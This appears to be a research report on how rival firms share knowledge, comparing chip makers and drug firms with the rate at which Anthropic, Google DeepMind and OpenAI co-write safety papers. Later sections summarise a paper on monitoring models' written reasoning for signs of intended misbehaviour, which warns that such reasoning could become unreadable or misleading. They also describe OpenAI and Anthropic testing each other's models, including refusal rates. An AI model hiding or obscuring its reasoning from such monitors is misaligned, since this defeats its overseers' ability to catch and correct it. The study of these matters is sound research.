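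Some firms paid for what they learned, so not all of this was a knowledge spillover. SEMATECH bought IBM's data, and Novellus paid IBM a royalty on their machine. IBM also licensed its process to other chip makers from 1998, presumably because it expected something in return. But IBM received no royalty from the other equipment makers, and nothing from AMD's exchange with Motorola, although Motorola's process drew heavily on IBM's ideas.

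### How engineers elsewhere learned from competitors

IBM was unusually secretive, so the copper case may not be typical of how chip makers learned from each other. In *How Does Knowledge Flow?*, Appleyard (1996) asked 134 employees of chip makers and their equipment suppliers across the industry how technical knowledge passed between companies. Of these, 96 worked for American firms and 27 for Japanese ones. Respondents shared knowledge both publicly and privately, despite strong competition. Employees of American firms preferred private channels, such as personal contacts, while those of Japanese firms preferred public ones. Most channels put few limits on how recipients could use the knowledge.

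*Profiles of HR and Knowledge Management Systems in Japanese and U.S. Semiconductor Companies* (Appleyard and Brown, 2007) reports a smaller survey from the mid-1990s of 35 engineers at three leading Japanese chip makers and 27 at two leading American ones. The engineers rated how important each channel was for getting technical information from other chip companies, from 1 (not important) to 7 (very important).

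| Channel | Japan | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Membership of a consortium | 2.5 | 5.3 |
| Trade journals | 4.6 | 5.1 |
| Conferences | 5.1 | 4.8 |
| Face-to-face meetings | 3.6 | 4.3 |
| Personal telephone calls | 3.0 | 4.3 |
| Patents | 4.3 | 2.0 |
| Taking apart competitors' products | 2.9 | 1.9 |

The American engineers rated consortia highest, which fits the importance of SEMATECH in the copper case. The Japanese engineers relied more on patents and were slower than the Americans to ask someone outside the company about a technical problem. The study covered only five companies, so these differences may reflect the firms' habits rather than the two countries'. Appleyard and Brown describe their sample as unrepresentative.

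Both groups gave conferences and trade journals high scores, so published material was more useful to them than the copper case alone would suggest. It may be enough to keep engineers up to date with competitors' work, even if it rarely contains the details needed to copy that work. The survey's list of channels did not include writing a paper with a competitor, so it cannot show how engineers would have rated doing so.

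Published material was also more important in chips than in steel, according to Appleyard. The best-known evidence that competitors trade know-how informally comes from American steelmakers. Schrader (1990), in *Informal technology transfer between firms*, surveyed 294 technical managers at specialty steel firms and minimills, which make steel mainly from scrap. The survey found that employees often gave technical advice to colleagues at other companies, including direct competitors. The managers' decisions about when to help were broadly consistent with their employers' economic interests.

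Eric von Hippel's *Cooperation Between Rivals* reports similar trading among steel minimills, based mostly on telephone interviews with plant managers. The four largest firms all traded know-how about their production processes, although only two did much development of their own. This kind of exchange takes little more than a telephone call, and neither side needs to write it up. If chip engineers did the same, most of what they told competitors would never have appeared in journals.

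### Did competitors write any copper papers together?

Only 32 of the 413 copper articles, or about 8 per cent, had authors from more than one organisation. Lim does not list the organisations, so it is unclear whether competing chip makers wrote any of them together. Many probably came from two universities, or from a university and a company. The 413 articles exclude conference papers.

Even a complete list of the 32 would be a weak test. At chip makers' overall rate of 1.3 per cent, the 109 copper papers from companies would include only one or two joint papers between firms, and almost a quarter of the time there would be none. So a lack of joint copper papers between competitors would not show that they avoided working together on this subject in particular.

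The case shows that a lot of know-how can pass between competitors even when the firms receiving it publish little or nothing. A low rate of joint papers between rivals is therefore poor evidence that firms in an industry learn little from each other. The case does not show that joint papers carry no knowledge, because it compares firms by how much they published, not by whom they published with. A joint paper by IBM and Motorola might have reflected a close exchange, or it might have contained only what both companies were willing to make public.

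There is weak evidence that joint papers can reflect real exchanges of know-how, though between suppliers and customers rather than competitors. Applied Materials said it had learned about copper mainly by working with its customers. Lim identified some of them, including Motorola, AMD, Intel and Fujitsu, partly from conference papers on copper that they had written with Applied Materials. But suppliers and customers have less reason than competitors to withhold what they know from each other. Researchers would have to compare many firms to find out whether joint papers between competitors are as informative, because a single technique produces too few such papers.

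## Do firms that publish with others learn or invent more?

Several studies have compared many firms, and most find that those with more co-authors or research partners invent more, at least for some kinds of partner. However, the partners are nearly always universities or small biotechnology companies rather than competitors. It is also hard to tell whether partners make a firm more inventive or inventive firms attract more partners.

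### Drug firms and publicly funded scientists

In a much-cited study, *Absorptive Capacity, Coauthoring Behavior, and the Organization of Research in Drug Discovery*, Cockburn and Henderson (1998) measured drug firms' "connectedness" to outside science using papers that company scientists wrote with publicly funded researchers. They found that better-connected firms did better at discovering drugs. In a working-paper version, *Public-Private Interaction and the Productivity of Pharmaceutical Research* (1997), they measured performance as important patents per dollar of research. McKelvey and Rake (2016), in *Product innovation success based on cancer research in the pharmaceutical industry*, describe important patents as those a firm had obtained in at least two of three markets: the United States, Western Europe and Japan.

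Better-connected firms also managed their scientists differently. Some drug firms promoted scientists partly for their reputation among outside researchers, and Cockburn and Henderson (2001) write in *Publicly Funded Science and the Productivity of the Pharmaceutical Industry* that the most productive firms began to reward their scientists this way. Such a firm would probably write more papers with universities and hire good scientists more easily. Joint papers could therefore be a sign of a well-run laboratory without causing its discoveries.

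The history of individual drugs makes it plausible that the connection itself matters. Two industry experts chose the 21 drugs introduced between 1965 and 1992 that had changed treatment the most. Firms developed only five of them with essentially no help from publicly funded research.

This evidence is about firms' ties to public science, not their ties to competitors. A paper by Merck and Pfizer alone would not have raised either firm's connectedness score, but adding a university co-author would have raised both.

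### New cancer drugs

McKelvey and Rake tested whether firms with more co-authors later had more new products. They collected 17,259 articles on 30 cancer conditions. For each of 139 firms, they counted the organisations it had published with between 1998 and 2002 and the new cancer drugs it won FDA approval for between 2004 and 2008.

They also counted indirect partners, which are organisations that had published with one of the firm's partners. If a firm wrote a paper with a university, and the university wrote another with a hospital, the hospital was the firm's indirect partner. The percentages in the table come from models that also took account of each firm's size, research spending, type of business and home region.

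| Type of partner | Average number per firm | Approved drugs per extra partner | Statistical significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All direct partners | 6.7 | +2.3% | 10% level |
| Direct, academic | 4.4 | +3.3% | 10% level |
| Direct, biotechnology | 0.2 | +23% | not significant |
| All indirect partners | 140 | +0.5% | 1% level |
| Indirect, academic | 98 | +0.8% | 1% level |
| Indirect, biotechnology | 5.9 | +6.0% | 5% level |

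The percentage for each indirect partner looks small, but firms had many of them. Having 148 more indirect partners (one standard deviation) was associated with about twice as many approved drugs, while having 11 more direct partners (also one standard deviation) was associated with about 30 per cent more. McKelvey and Rake conclude that firms benefit mainly from what their partners learn elsewhere.

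That conclusion goes further than the evidence. A firm with many direct partners usually has many indirect ones too. Because the two counts were so closely related, McKelvey and Rake tested each in a separate model, so the results cannot show whether indirect partners would help a firm that had no more direct partners than other firms. All the estimates also depend on very few successes, since only ten of the 139 firms had an approved drug, with 13 drugs in total.

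McKelvey and Rake found no significant link between direct biotechnology partners and new drugs. They suggest that biotechnology companies mainly supplied methods and promising compounds, or that large drug firms had built up the same skills themselves. A real benefit could also have gone undetected, because their estimate of 23 per cent, though the largest in the table, is very uncertain. Few firms had any such partners, and in an earlier version, *Research network position and innovative performance* (2013), they call these joint papers "a rather rare event".

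McKelvey and Rake give no separate estimate for papers between large drug firms. Firms had 6.7 direct partners on average, of which about two were neither academic institutions nor biotechnology companies. This group must include any competing drug firms, but also other kinds of company and probably hospitals outside universities. McKelvey and Rake also credited each paper to whichever company owned the firm in 2008, which hides joint papers by competitors that had merged by then.

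### University alliances and shared patents

Firms may differ in how much they gain from the same partner. In *Direct and mediated ties to universities*, Belderbos, Gilsing and Suzuki followed 33 large drug firms in the United States, Europe and Japan from 1995 to 2002. Using alliance records and news reports, they found 151 research collaborations between these firms and universities. They also counted indirect ties, in which a firm worked with a biotechnology company that was working with a university. They measured invention by how often later patents cited a firm's biotechnology patents within five years.

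The researchers used joint papers only to check their list of collaborations. Nearly 90 per cent of the university collaborations had also led to joint papers, which is good evidence that cooperation between firms and universities usually shows up in author lists. Author lists probably miss more of the cooperation between competitors.

The benefit of a partner seemed to depend on a firm's own basic research. Among the half of firms that published the most basic research relative to their patents, each extra university collaboration was associated with 14 per cent more citations. Among the other half, university collaborations had no detectable effect, but each extra tie through a biotechnology company was associated with 2.3 per cent more citations. This fits Cohen and Levinthal's argument that a firm needs its own research to make use of other people's. But the results weakened or disappeared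 when Belderbos and colleagues divided the firms at a different point.

In *Global R&D and Firm Innovation*, Phene and Jandhyala (2015) studied the "scientific connectedness" of 92 American chip makers from 2000 to 2005. They measured it by counting the intergovernmental organisations for sharing knowledge that the United States belongs to along with the countries where a firm does research. The measure does not include joint papers. A firm whose score was one standard deviation higher had 13 per cent more patents the following year.

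Phene and Jandhyala also recorded the share of each firm's patents filed jointly with another firm, a measure much closer to joint papers. Chip makers with a higher share later obtained more patents. The other firm could have been a supplier or customer rather than a competitor.

### Following knowledge through patent citations

A firm can invent more without having learned anything from its partners, so other scholars have tried to trace the knowledge itself. If a chip maker starts citing another firm's patents more often after the two form an alliance, it has probably learned something from that firm. Mowery, Oxley and Silverman (1996), in *Strategic Alliances and Interfirm Knowledge Transfer*, applied this idea to 792 alliances from 1985 and 1986, each with at least one American firm. For firms i and j, they calculated:

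cross-citation rate = citations to j's patents in i's patents / all citations in i's patents

If ten of the 1,000 citations in firm i's patents are to firm j's patents, the rate is 1 per cent. Mowery and colleagues compared the rates before and after each alliance began. They did the same for 858 random pairs of firms that had no alliance with each other.

On average, citations between allied firms did not rise significantly more than citations between unallied firms. But they did change more, as some allies became more alike in their technology and others grew less alike. Mowery and colleagues explain that an alliance may let a firm use its partner's skills without learning them, as when one company designs a chip and another manufactures it.

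The random pairs are an imperfect comparison because, as Mowery and colleagues also found, firms tended to choose partners whose patents they already cited. Two firms picked at random may work in unrelated fields and rarely cite each other in any year, so their citation rate can't fall much and is unlikely to rise. This alone could explain some of the difference between allied and unallied firms.

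Citations between the partners rose in 191 of the alliances. The increase was larger when the partners jointly owned a company than when they only had a contract. Among contracts, it was smaller for one-way deals such as licences than for deals in which both sides contributed technology. Firms that had cited their partner more before the alliance also learned more from it, which again fits the idea of absorptive capacity. But firms that spent more on research relative to their sales did not learn detectably more.

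Gomes-Casseres, Hagedoorn and Jaffe (2006) also used patent citations in *Do alliances promote knowledge flows?*, and found that more knowledge passed between allied firms than between unallied ones, though less than between units of a single firm. This is compatible with the earlier result, because firms may choose partners whose technology they already use. Allies would then cite each other more than unallied firms do, even if the alliance added nothing.

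The answer can also depend on when a study measures learning. *The temporal effects of relative and firm-level absorptive capacity on interorganizational learning* (Schildt, Keil and Maula, 2012) found that learning between allies tended to rise and then fall, so a comparison made very early or very late in an alliance could miss most of the learning.

As in the copper case, citations are an imperfect record of what inventors learn. A patent may cite work that its inventors never read, because an examiner settles the final list. Inventors can also learn a great deal from unwritten skills and secret recipes, which leave no patent to cite. Mowery and colleagues acknowledge this problem but assume that unwritten know-how tends to move along with patented knowledge. That assumption is reasonable when engineers from two firms work side by side, but less so when a firm shares its patents and keeps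 everything else secret.

### Useful partners or able firms?

Good scientists attract co-authors and also invent more, so firms with more partners can have more patents even if the partners contribute nothing. For example, a drug firm with excellent scientists might have ten university partners and 40 patents a year, while one with weaker scientists has two partners and ten patents.

One remedy is a method called fixed effects, which compares each firm only with itself in other years. If the first firm goes from 10 partners to 12 and still obtains 40 patents, that counts as evidence against a benefit, even if the firm remains far ahead of the second. Belderbos and colleagues used this method, and Phene and Jandhyala used it to check their main results.

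Fixed effects remove only the differences between firms that stay the same throughout the study. If a new research director hires better scientists, the firm may gain co-authors and inventions at the same time, and the co-authorship would wrongly appear to have caused the inventions. Belderbos and colleagues could not rule out such explanations, so they describe their results as correlations.

Another remedy is to count a firm's partners in one period and its inventions in a later one. This year's patents cannot have caused last year's partnerships. But firms often know a project is going well long before they apply for a patent, and a promising project may attract partners. The order is even less certain with joint papers. Firms usually apply for a patent before they publish, so a paper may describe work that had already produced its main invention.

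The lag is a particular problem in the cancer study. Cockburn and Henderson write that it takes 12 to 14 years on average to turn a discovery into a drug doctors can give patients. At that pace, firms would have discovered the drugs approved between 2004 and 2008 in the first half of the 1990s, before any of the joint papers that McKelvey and Rake counted. Co-authors could have helped develop and test these drugs, but usually not discover them. Some of the papers may have come from the testing, in which case a firm had many co-authors because it already had a promising drug. This is less likely to explain the results for indirect partners, which were much the same when McKelvey and Rake counted only papers in basic research journals.

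McKelvey and Rake also tested whether firms' existing ability explained their results by adding each firm's earlier drug approvals, in all diseases, to their models. The link between direct partners and new cancer drugs was then no longer significant, while the link with indirect partners remained. Losing the link with direct partners is what one would expect if successful firms simply attract more co-authors, although a weak result based on ten firms could disappear for many reasons. In another test, firms with more cancer drugs in the earlier period did not go on to gain more partners, which is evidence against this explanation.

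Learning can also come before cooperation. In *Knowledge Spillovers and Alliance Formation* (2014), Phene and Tallman studied pairs of firms in which knowledge had already spilled over from one to the other, and found that some features of the spillover helped predict whether the two would form an alliance. Similarly, two rivals might write a paper together because one had already learned from the other and wanted to learn more.

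### Evidence on competitors

Only Mowery and colleagues give an estimate for firms that were likely to be rivals. They recorded whether allied firms shared a four-digit industry code, which the American government used to classify firms by their main business. In the 191 alliances where citations rose, the rise was smaller between firms that shared a code, as one would expect if competitors guard their knowledge more carefully.

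This result is weak. It appeared when Mowery and colleagues measured the two partners' learning together, but not when they measured each firm's separately. Only about 15 of the 191 alliances were between firms with the same code. The code is also a crude test of rivalry, because two semiconductor firms may make chips for entirely different uses.

Rivals may find it easy to learn from each other and still have good reasons not to share their own knowledge. Özman and Llerena (2014), in *Strategic alliances and knowledge flows between firms*, found that allies learned more when their technologies already overlapped, as competitors' technologies usually do. But Rademaker, Friedmann and Lavie (2022), in *Knowledge Spillover and the Learning of Knowledge Protection in Alliances*, studied 529 alliances of East Asian firms between 1999 and 2015 and found that firms skilled at getting past a partner's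 defences became better at protecting their own knowledge in later alliances.

Drug firms seem to benefit from their competitors' research. Cockburn and Henderson report from their earlier work that competitors' research significantly affected how productive a drug firm's own research was. A firm can benefit this way without co-authoring the papers, as with IBM's copper papers.

None of these studies compares rivals that published together with similar rivals that did not. Results for firms that publish with universities are a poor substitute, because a university wants to publish what it finds and does not sell a competing drug. A firm may therefore learn much less from publishing with a rival than with a university. It could also learn more, since a competitor is more likely to know how to solve the firm's practical problems.

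## How often do rival AI labs write safety papers together?

Nobody has published a count of the safety papers that two or more frontier labs wrote together. Several researchers have collected the labs' safety papers, but mostly to see which subjects the labs study or how much influence they have. An estimate therefore has to rest on each lab's total number of safety papers, the number of joint papers expected by chance, and a list of known joint papers.

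### What each data set counts as safety

The most useful count starts with all 55,794 papers that three leading machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) accepted from 2019 to 2026, excluding NeurIPS 2026. A language model used each paper's title and abstract to sort it into one of four classes: AI safety, truthfulness and reliability, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. The safety class is fairly narrow, covering risks from the most advanced AI and misalignment, where an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. It contains 2,328 papers, or 4.2 per cent of the total.

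Google DeepMind appears on 107 of these papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. Outsiders often led the work, and Google DeepMind seems to have led only 42 of its 107 papers. The totals are probably too low, because the automated search missed about a tenth of affiliations. The count also leaves out workshop papers, company reports, blog posts and preprints (papers released online without waiting for a journal or conference). A lot of safety research appears only in those forms.

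A broader rule for what counts as a safety paper gives a much higher total. Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, searched twelve conferences from 2020 to 2025 for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model check the matches. Of the 6,442 papers they kept, 2,874 matched only safety keywords. The three-conference count has 1,329 safety papers through 2025, even though it includes two large 2025 conferences that Roytburg and Miller could not yet cover. They also mapped co-authorship, but only to see whether safety researchers worked with ethics researchers.

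*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) covers only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. It includes 80 papers from January 2022 to July 2024 on how to develop AI systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale harm through accidents or misuse. A paper qualified if a lab had published it on its website or if the first author worked at a lab. This rule excludes many papers that outsiders led, even if researchers from two labs helped write them.

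*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) uses the broadest definition of safety research. It covers 1,178 papers on "safety and reliability" from five companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025, including work on bias, privacy and the effects of products already in use. Most of the analysis uses fractional counting, which divides each paper's credit equally among its authors, so the totals cannot show how many papers had authors from two labs. The figure of 1,178 may also include some papers twice, because it is exactly the sum of 795 university papers and 383 company papers, yet Strauss and colleagues mention a small amount of co-authorship between universities and companies.

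Social-science doctoral students compiled a much smaller collection of 200 papers from 2015 to 2025 that safety researchers treat as essential reading. The papers have 1,815 authors at 363 institutions. The three labs had more papers than any other institution but were much less central to the network than leading universities, so the students described them as insular. But their measure of centrality depends on ties to well-connected institutions, so a lab could rank low on it and still write regularly with a rival. A broader selection of papers might also give a different result, since one fellowship programme alone has contributed to about 185 safety papers.

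*List of AI safety papers from companies, 2023–2024*, a collection for comparing the labs' output, mostly leaves out collaborations.

None of these sources gives the number of papers for each pair of labs. Much of the underlying data is public, so anyone could probably count them by going through the author affiliations.

### What chance alone would give

For now, the conference totals provide a baseline. The table shows how many joint papers to expect if the labs' names were distributed at random across the 2,328 safety papers.

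| Pair | Papers of each lab | Expected joint papers |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind and OpenAI | 107 and 74 | 3.4 |
| Google DeepMind and Anthropic | 107 and 51 | 2.3 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 74 and 51 | 1.6 |
| All three pairs | | 7.4 |

Seven joint papers would be about 3 per cent of the papers involving any of the three labs. A paper involving all three counts as three pairings, so there could be fewer than seven separate papers.

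An actual count would have to be far from seven to mean much, because by chance alone the total would fall between 3 and 13 about 95 per cent of the time. OpenAI and Anthropic would have no joint papers about one time in five.

The baseline is also rough because it adds together years in which the field was very different in size. The conferences accepted nine safety papers in 2019 and 999 in 2026, and two labs were much more likely to meet by chance when the field was small. Suppose Google DeepMind wrote 30 of its papers and OpenAI 25 of its papers before 2024, when the conferences had accepted only 215 safety papers in all. Calculating the two periods separately would raise the expected number for this pair from 3.4 to 5.3:

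(30 × 25) / 215 + (77 × 49) / 2,113 = 3.5 + 1.8 = 5.3

The correction could be in the opposite direction for two labs if one published mostly early and the other mostly late. Anthropic, for example, was founded only in 2021. A proper baseline would need each lab's yearly totals.

University papers make a bigger difference. Most of the 2,328 papers have no author at any frontier lab, and only about 600 have a confirmed link to one of the safety organisations, programmes or funders that the count tracked. If the labs find their partners within that smaller group, the number of pairings expected by chance rises from 7 to 29. The seven actual pairings either match the number expected by chance or are about a quarter of it, depending on which papers should be counted.

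The missed affiliations matter less, because missing one in ten at random would reduce the actual and expected numbers of joint papers by the same proportion and leave their ratio unchanged.

### Known joint papers

The labs' best-known joint papers are position papers, which argue for a policy or a line of research. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) argued that developers should test whether a model could cause extreme harm, for instance through cyberattacks, and whether it is inclined to do so. Worrying results would be a reason to delay or pause training. Ten of the 21 authors worked at Google DeepMind, two at OpenAI and one at Anthropic.

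The paper with the most authors, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), is about models that write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer. Developers can have another program read this reasoning for signs that a model intends to misbehave. The paper warned that some training methods and new model designs could make the reasoning unreadable or misleading, and asked developers to consider this when deciding how to build and release models.

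Of the 41 authors, 11 worked at Google DeepMind, six at OpenAI, five at Anthropic and one each at Meta and Amazon. The two first authors came from outside the labs, one from the British government's AI Security Institute and the other from Apollo Research, a safety research organisation. The three senior authors came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. None of the authors wrote on behalf of their employers, so the paper is not evidence of an agreement between the companies.

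A third position paper counts only if safety is defined broadly. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) treats preventing harm as necessary but incomplete, and calls for AI systems that also help people flourish. Seven of its 16 authors worked at Google DeepMind, one at OpenAI and one at Anthropic, while the first author was at Oxford.

The labs have also worked together on experiments, mainly in interpretability, the study of how models work internally. In August 2025 Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues published a long online report on tracing how a language model reaches an answer step by step. Lin (2025), in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, names the organisations behind it as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the smaller groups Goodfire AI, EleutherAI and Decode.

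Anthropic's researchers had earlier used the method on one of the company's Claude models. The method graphs the internal features that influence a model's next word. Several groups then rebuilt it for models that anyone can download. When they gave Google's small Gemma 2 model a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active before features for saying "Austin". The report also describes the method's failures, such as breaking up the spiral pattern in which some models seem to represent numbers.

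Jack Lindsey of Anthropic and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind wrote the overview of methods with Tom McGrath of Goodfire. Other authors wrote the sections on what the method had revealed and how to train its components. The report is therefore good evidence that researchers at the two labs worked on a shared tool and compared views, but weaker evidence that they ran experiments together.

An older joint experiment had much greater commercial consequences. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train AI systems using people's choices between pairs of behaviours. This was an early form of reinforcement learning from human feedback. Delaney and colleagues say that the method began as a safety technique but also makes chatbots more helpful, and that publishing research of this kind can put a company at a disadvantage. Rival labs' joint safety papers can therefore include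 work that is valuable to both.

| Paper | Type | Google DeepMind authors | OpenAI authors | Anthropic authors | All authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shevlane and colleagues, May 2023 | Position | 10 | 2 | 1 | 21 |
| Korbak and colleagues, July 2025 | Position | 11 | 6 | 5 | 41 |
| Lindsey and colleagues, August 2025 | Experiments | Some | None | Some | 18 |
| Laukkonen and colleagues, May 2026 | Position | 7 | 1 | 1 | 16 |

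Google DeepMind researchers co-wrote all four of these recent papers. None is a joint evaluation, in which two labs test a model together and publish the results.

The four papers contain ten pairings of labs, but that number is not comparable with the baseline of 7.4. The papers came out as preprints or web pages, which the conference count leaves out unless a conference later accepts them. The list is also incomplete and probably favours position papers, because a joint statement by well-known people at rival labs is easier to notice than a technical paper with two labs among a dozen affiliations.

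Calculating a rate requires the total number of safety papers as well as a list of the joint ones. If the 2023 paper on extreme risks is one of the 80 that Delaney and colleagues collected, and no other paper among them has authors from two labs, the rate for 2022 to mid-2024 would be 1.25 per cent. If one joint paper was overlooked, the rate would be 2.5 per cent.

### New jobs and fellowships

A paper can carry two labs' names because an author changed jobs, and the same is true of drug firms and chip makers. A January 2025 survey of unsolved problems in interpretability has authors at Google DeepMind and a footnote marking work done before joining Anthropic.

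Classifying authors by their latest employer can cause the opposite problem. Daniel Kokotajlo signed the 2023 paper on extreme risks as an OpenAI employee and the 2025 paper on models' reasoning as a member of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Using the later affiliation would leave the 2023 paper with one OpenAI author instead of two. Anthropic has only one author on the 2023 paper, and OpenAI and Anthropic have only one each on the 2026 paper, so reclassifying one author could remove a lab from either paper.

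People who have worked for more than one employer help connect the field. In the network of 200 papers, authors who listed different institutions on different papers made up less than a tenth of all authors, but more than 60 per cent of the quarter who did most to connect the others. Most of those who listed different institutions had moved in mid-career, often between a university and a company.

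Fellowships can also bring two labs onto one paper. MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with experienced mentors, led 48 papers in the conference count, more than Google DeepMind did. A fellow with a mentor at one lab might join another lab before their paper appears, or mentors from two labs might advise the same fellow. The companies would not have to agree on anything in either case. But fellowships can hide a lab's involvement, because some fellows list the university where they are studying.

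The interpretability report is a good example of how much labs can share this way. Participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme wrote the software for tracing a model's steps. It first worked on models from Google and Meta, and it used components that Google DeepMind had trained and released publicly, so the fellows could have used them without a joint paper.

No one has estimated how many of the labs' joint papers come from fellowships or changes of employer. An estimate would require tracing each author's career, much as Lim did for the copper engineers who left IBM.

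### Two labs that tested each other's models

The closest known exchange between two labs was in 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for safety problems. They published separate reports that August rather than a joint paper. According to iAfrica, the companies gave each other special access to versions of their models with fewer safeguards.

In the tests, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 refused to answer up to 70 per cent of questions when they were unsure. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered far more often but also made up more information. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, thought the right balance was probably in between, with OpenAI's models refusing more often and Anthropic's less often.

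Shortly after the tests, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to its models, alleging that OpenAI had broken its terms of service by using Claude data for competitive purposes. Rivals can evidently use access to a model for commercial purposes as well as safety research, much as they can use a drug firm's toxicity data to learn which compounds it is developing.

Despite the dispute, both labs planned to extend the tests to other risks and wanted Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta to do something similar. Nicholas Carlini, a safety researcher at Anthropic, hoped such tests would become regular. In OODA Loop's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*, Zaremba says the wider problem is how the industry can set a standard for safety and collaboration while companies compete for money, staff and users.

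A co-authorship count would treat the reports as two single-company papers, even though the exchange involved more access to a competitor's product than any of the position papers required. If the labs had combined the reports, the same tests would have produced a joint paper between rivals, and the only one in recent years known to be an evaluation.

A count of joint papers can also miss work that the labs publish through a shared organisation, just as it can miss chip makers' work published through SEMATECH. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), for example, cites a January 2026 brief on monitoring models' reasoning from the Frontier Model Forum, the labs' industry body.

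Some other documents list people from several rival labs but are not joint papers in the usual sense. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among many from governments, universities and non-profits. Consensus documents often name people who joined the discussions as well as those who wrote the text, so it is safer not to count this one. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports on a joint appeal asking the American government to help with a plan to slow AI development. The appeal shows that many employees of rival labs will sign the same statement, but signing a statement takes far less shared work than writing a research paper.

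### Joint papers on other AI subjects

To find out whether the labs cooperate more on safety than on other research, someone would have to count their joint papers in both areas. The available data are nearly enough for this, but they do not separate papers co-written by rivals from other papers.

For *Who is leading in AI?*, Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen (2023) collected 66,175 AI papers published by leading companies from 2010 to mid-2023. They credited a joint paper's citations to each company involved, but did not report how many joint papers there were. Their source, the OpenAlex database, had so little on OpenAI that they added 82 works by hand. Strauss and colleagues found no Anthropic papers in it. A count of joint papers based on OpenAlex alone would therefore miss Anthropic's.

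*Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) gives collaboration totals for individual companies. Google Research had 950 in computer vision and 808 in research on human language. These totals do not separate papers written with rivals from papers written with universities, and universities probably account for most of the collaborations.

*Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) finds that even papers by companies and universities together make up a much smaller share of AI preprints than random mixing would produce, after allowing for team size. For AI labs too, then, a low ratio of actual to expected joint papers would be weak evidence that rivalry kept them apart.

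The totals from Strauss and colleagues give a rough idea of how much companies write with outsiders of any kind. The five companies they studied appear on 383 safety papers and receive 255 credits, so the companies' own researchers had about 67 per cent of the authorship. On the companies' 2,157 other papers about generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content), they received 1,272 credits, or 59 per cent.

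Outsiders thus had a smaller part in the companies' safety papers than in their other papers. This may be partly because Strauss and colleagues took many of Anthropic's and OpenAI's papers from the companies' websites, which may favour in-house work. We also can't tell from the percentages how often rivals wrote together, because when two of the five companies share a paper, the credit for both counts towards the companies' total, just as it would if one of them had written the paper alone.

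## Is the AI labs' rate unusually high or low?

On the available figures, rival AI labs co-write safety papers about as often as rival drug firms and chip makers co-write papers of any kind, but the AI figure depends on only one or two papers. The table compares the drug firms that Rafols and colleagues studied, the chip makers in Lim's thesis and the AI safety papers that Delaney and colleagues collected. An empty cell means the evidence covers other kinds of joint paper but not those between rivals.

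| | Drug firms | Chip makers | AI labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 1995–2009 | 1985–1997 | January 2022 to July 2024 |
| Firms | The 15 largest in Europe and the United States | 84 to 86, including some suppliers | Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI |
| Papers in the count | 160,841 on all subjects | 77,417 journal articles on all relevant subjects | 80 safety papers that a lab led or put on its website |
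| Share with two or more of the firms | 1 to 3 per cent | 1.3 per cent | 1.25 per cent if one paper was joint, 2.5 per cent if two were |
| Stage of research | Mainly general knowledge, judging by maps of three firms' partners | Probably equipment, materials and measurement | One known paper, which argues for testing models |
| Evidence that joint papers carried knowledge between rivals | | | One later report (2025), on a shared research tool |

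### The case that the rate is high

Competitors rarely publish papers together. An average pair of the 15 drug firms shared about 49 papers in 15 years, while each firm published about 11,000. When competitors cooperated on a larger scale, public money or a regulator was usually involved. The Defense Department paid half of SEMATECH's budget, and the firms that pooled their kidney tests were preparing a submission to two regulators.

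AI labs have had no shared laboratory of that kind and no regulator offering to approve a joint result. Even so, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI signed the same position papers in 2023, 2025 and 2026. The 2025 paper also bears closely on the labs' products, because a lab that followed its advice on keeping models' reasoning readable might have to give up a better model.

However, the labs gave up little when their employees signed these papers. Those who signed the 2025 paper did not do so on behalf of their employers. They also had some outside help in organizing it, since neither first author worked at a lab and one worked for a public body.

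### The case that the rate is low

If a shared hazard makes competitors more willing to cooperate, AI labs should write safety papers together far more often than drug firms write papers together on any subject. Drug firms have shared safety research on a much larger scale than the labs have. Thirteen firms signed one paper on kidney tests, and 13 contributed to the eTOX database. Only one of the four recent joint papers by AI labs reports experiments. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, they published their results separately.

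The labs' leaders also describe the hazard as serious. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, lists loss of control over AI systems and their misuse for bioterrorism among the risks, and warns that a commercial race could make them worse.

But AI labs may have more reason than drug firms to compete on safety. Amodei writes in the same essay that Anthropic has tried to get AI companies to do so. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he adds that many recruits joined because of a particular responsible practice, and that other companies became more interested in it once candidates told them so. A lab that attracts staff this way has a reason to publish safety research under its own name, whereas a better kidney test does much less to distinguish one drug firm from another.

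The drug firms' record is also less impressive as a share of their work, because consortium papers were a tiny part of their output.

### The case that nobody can tell

Both arguments require a more reliable AI rate than anyone has. With one joint paper in 80, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.03 per cent to about 7 per cent. If the labs' true rate were 2.1 per cent, as Lim found for drug firms, a collection of 80 papers would include at most one joint paper about half the time. If it were 1.3 per cent, the chip makers' rate, the collection would include two or more over a quarter of the time. One or two joint papers would therefore be unsurprising at either rate.

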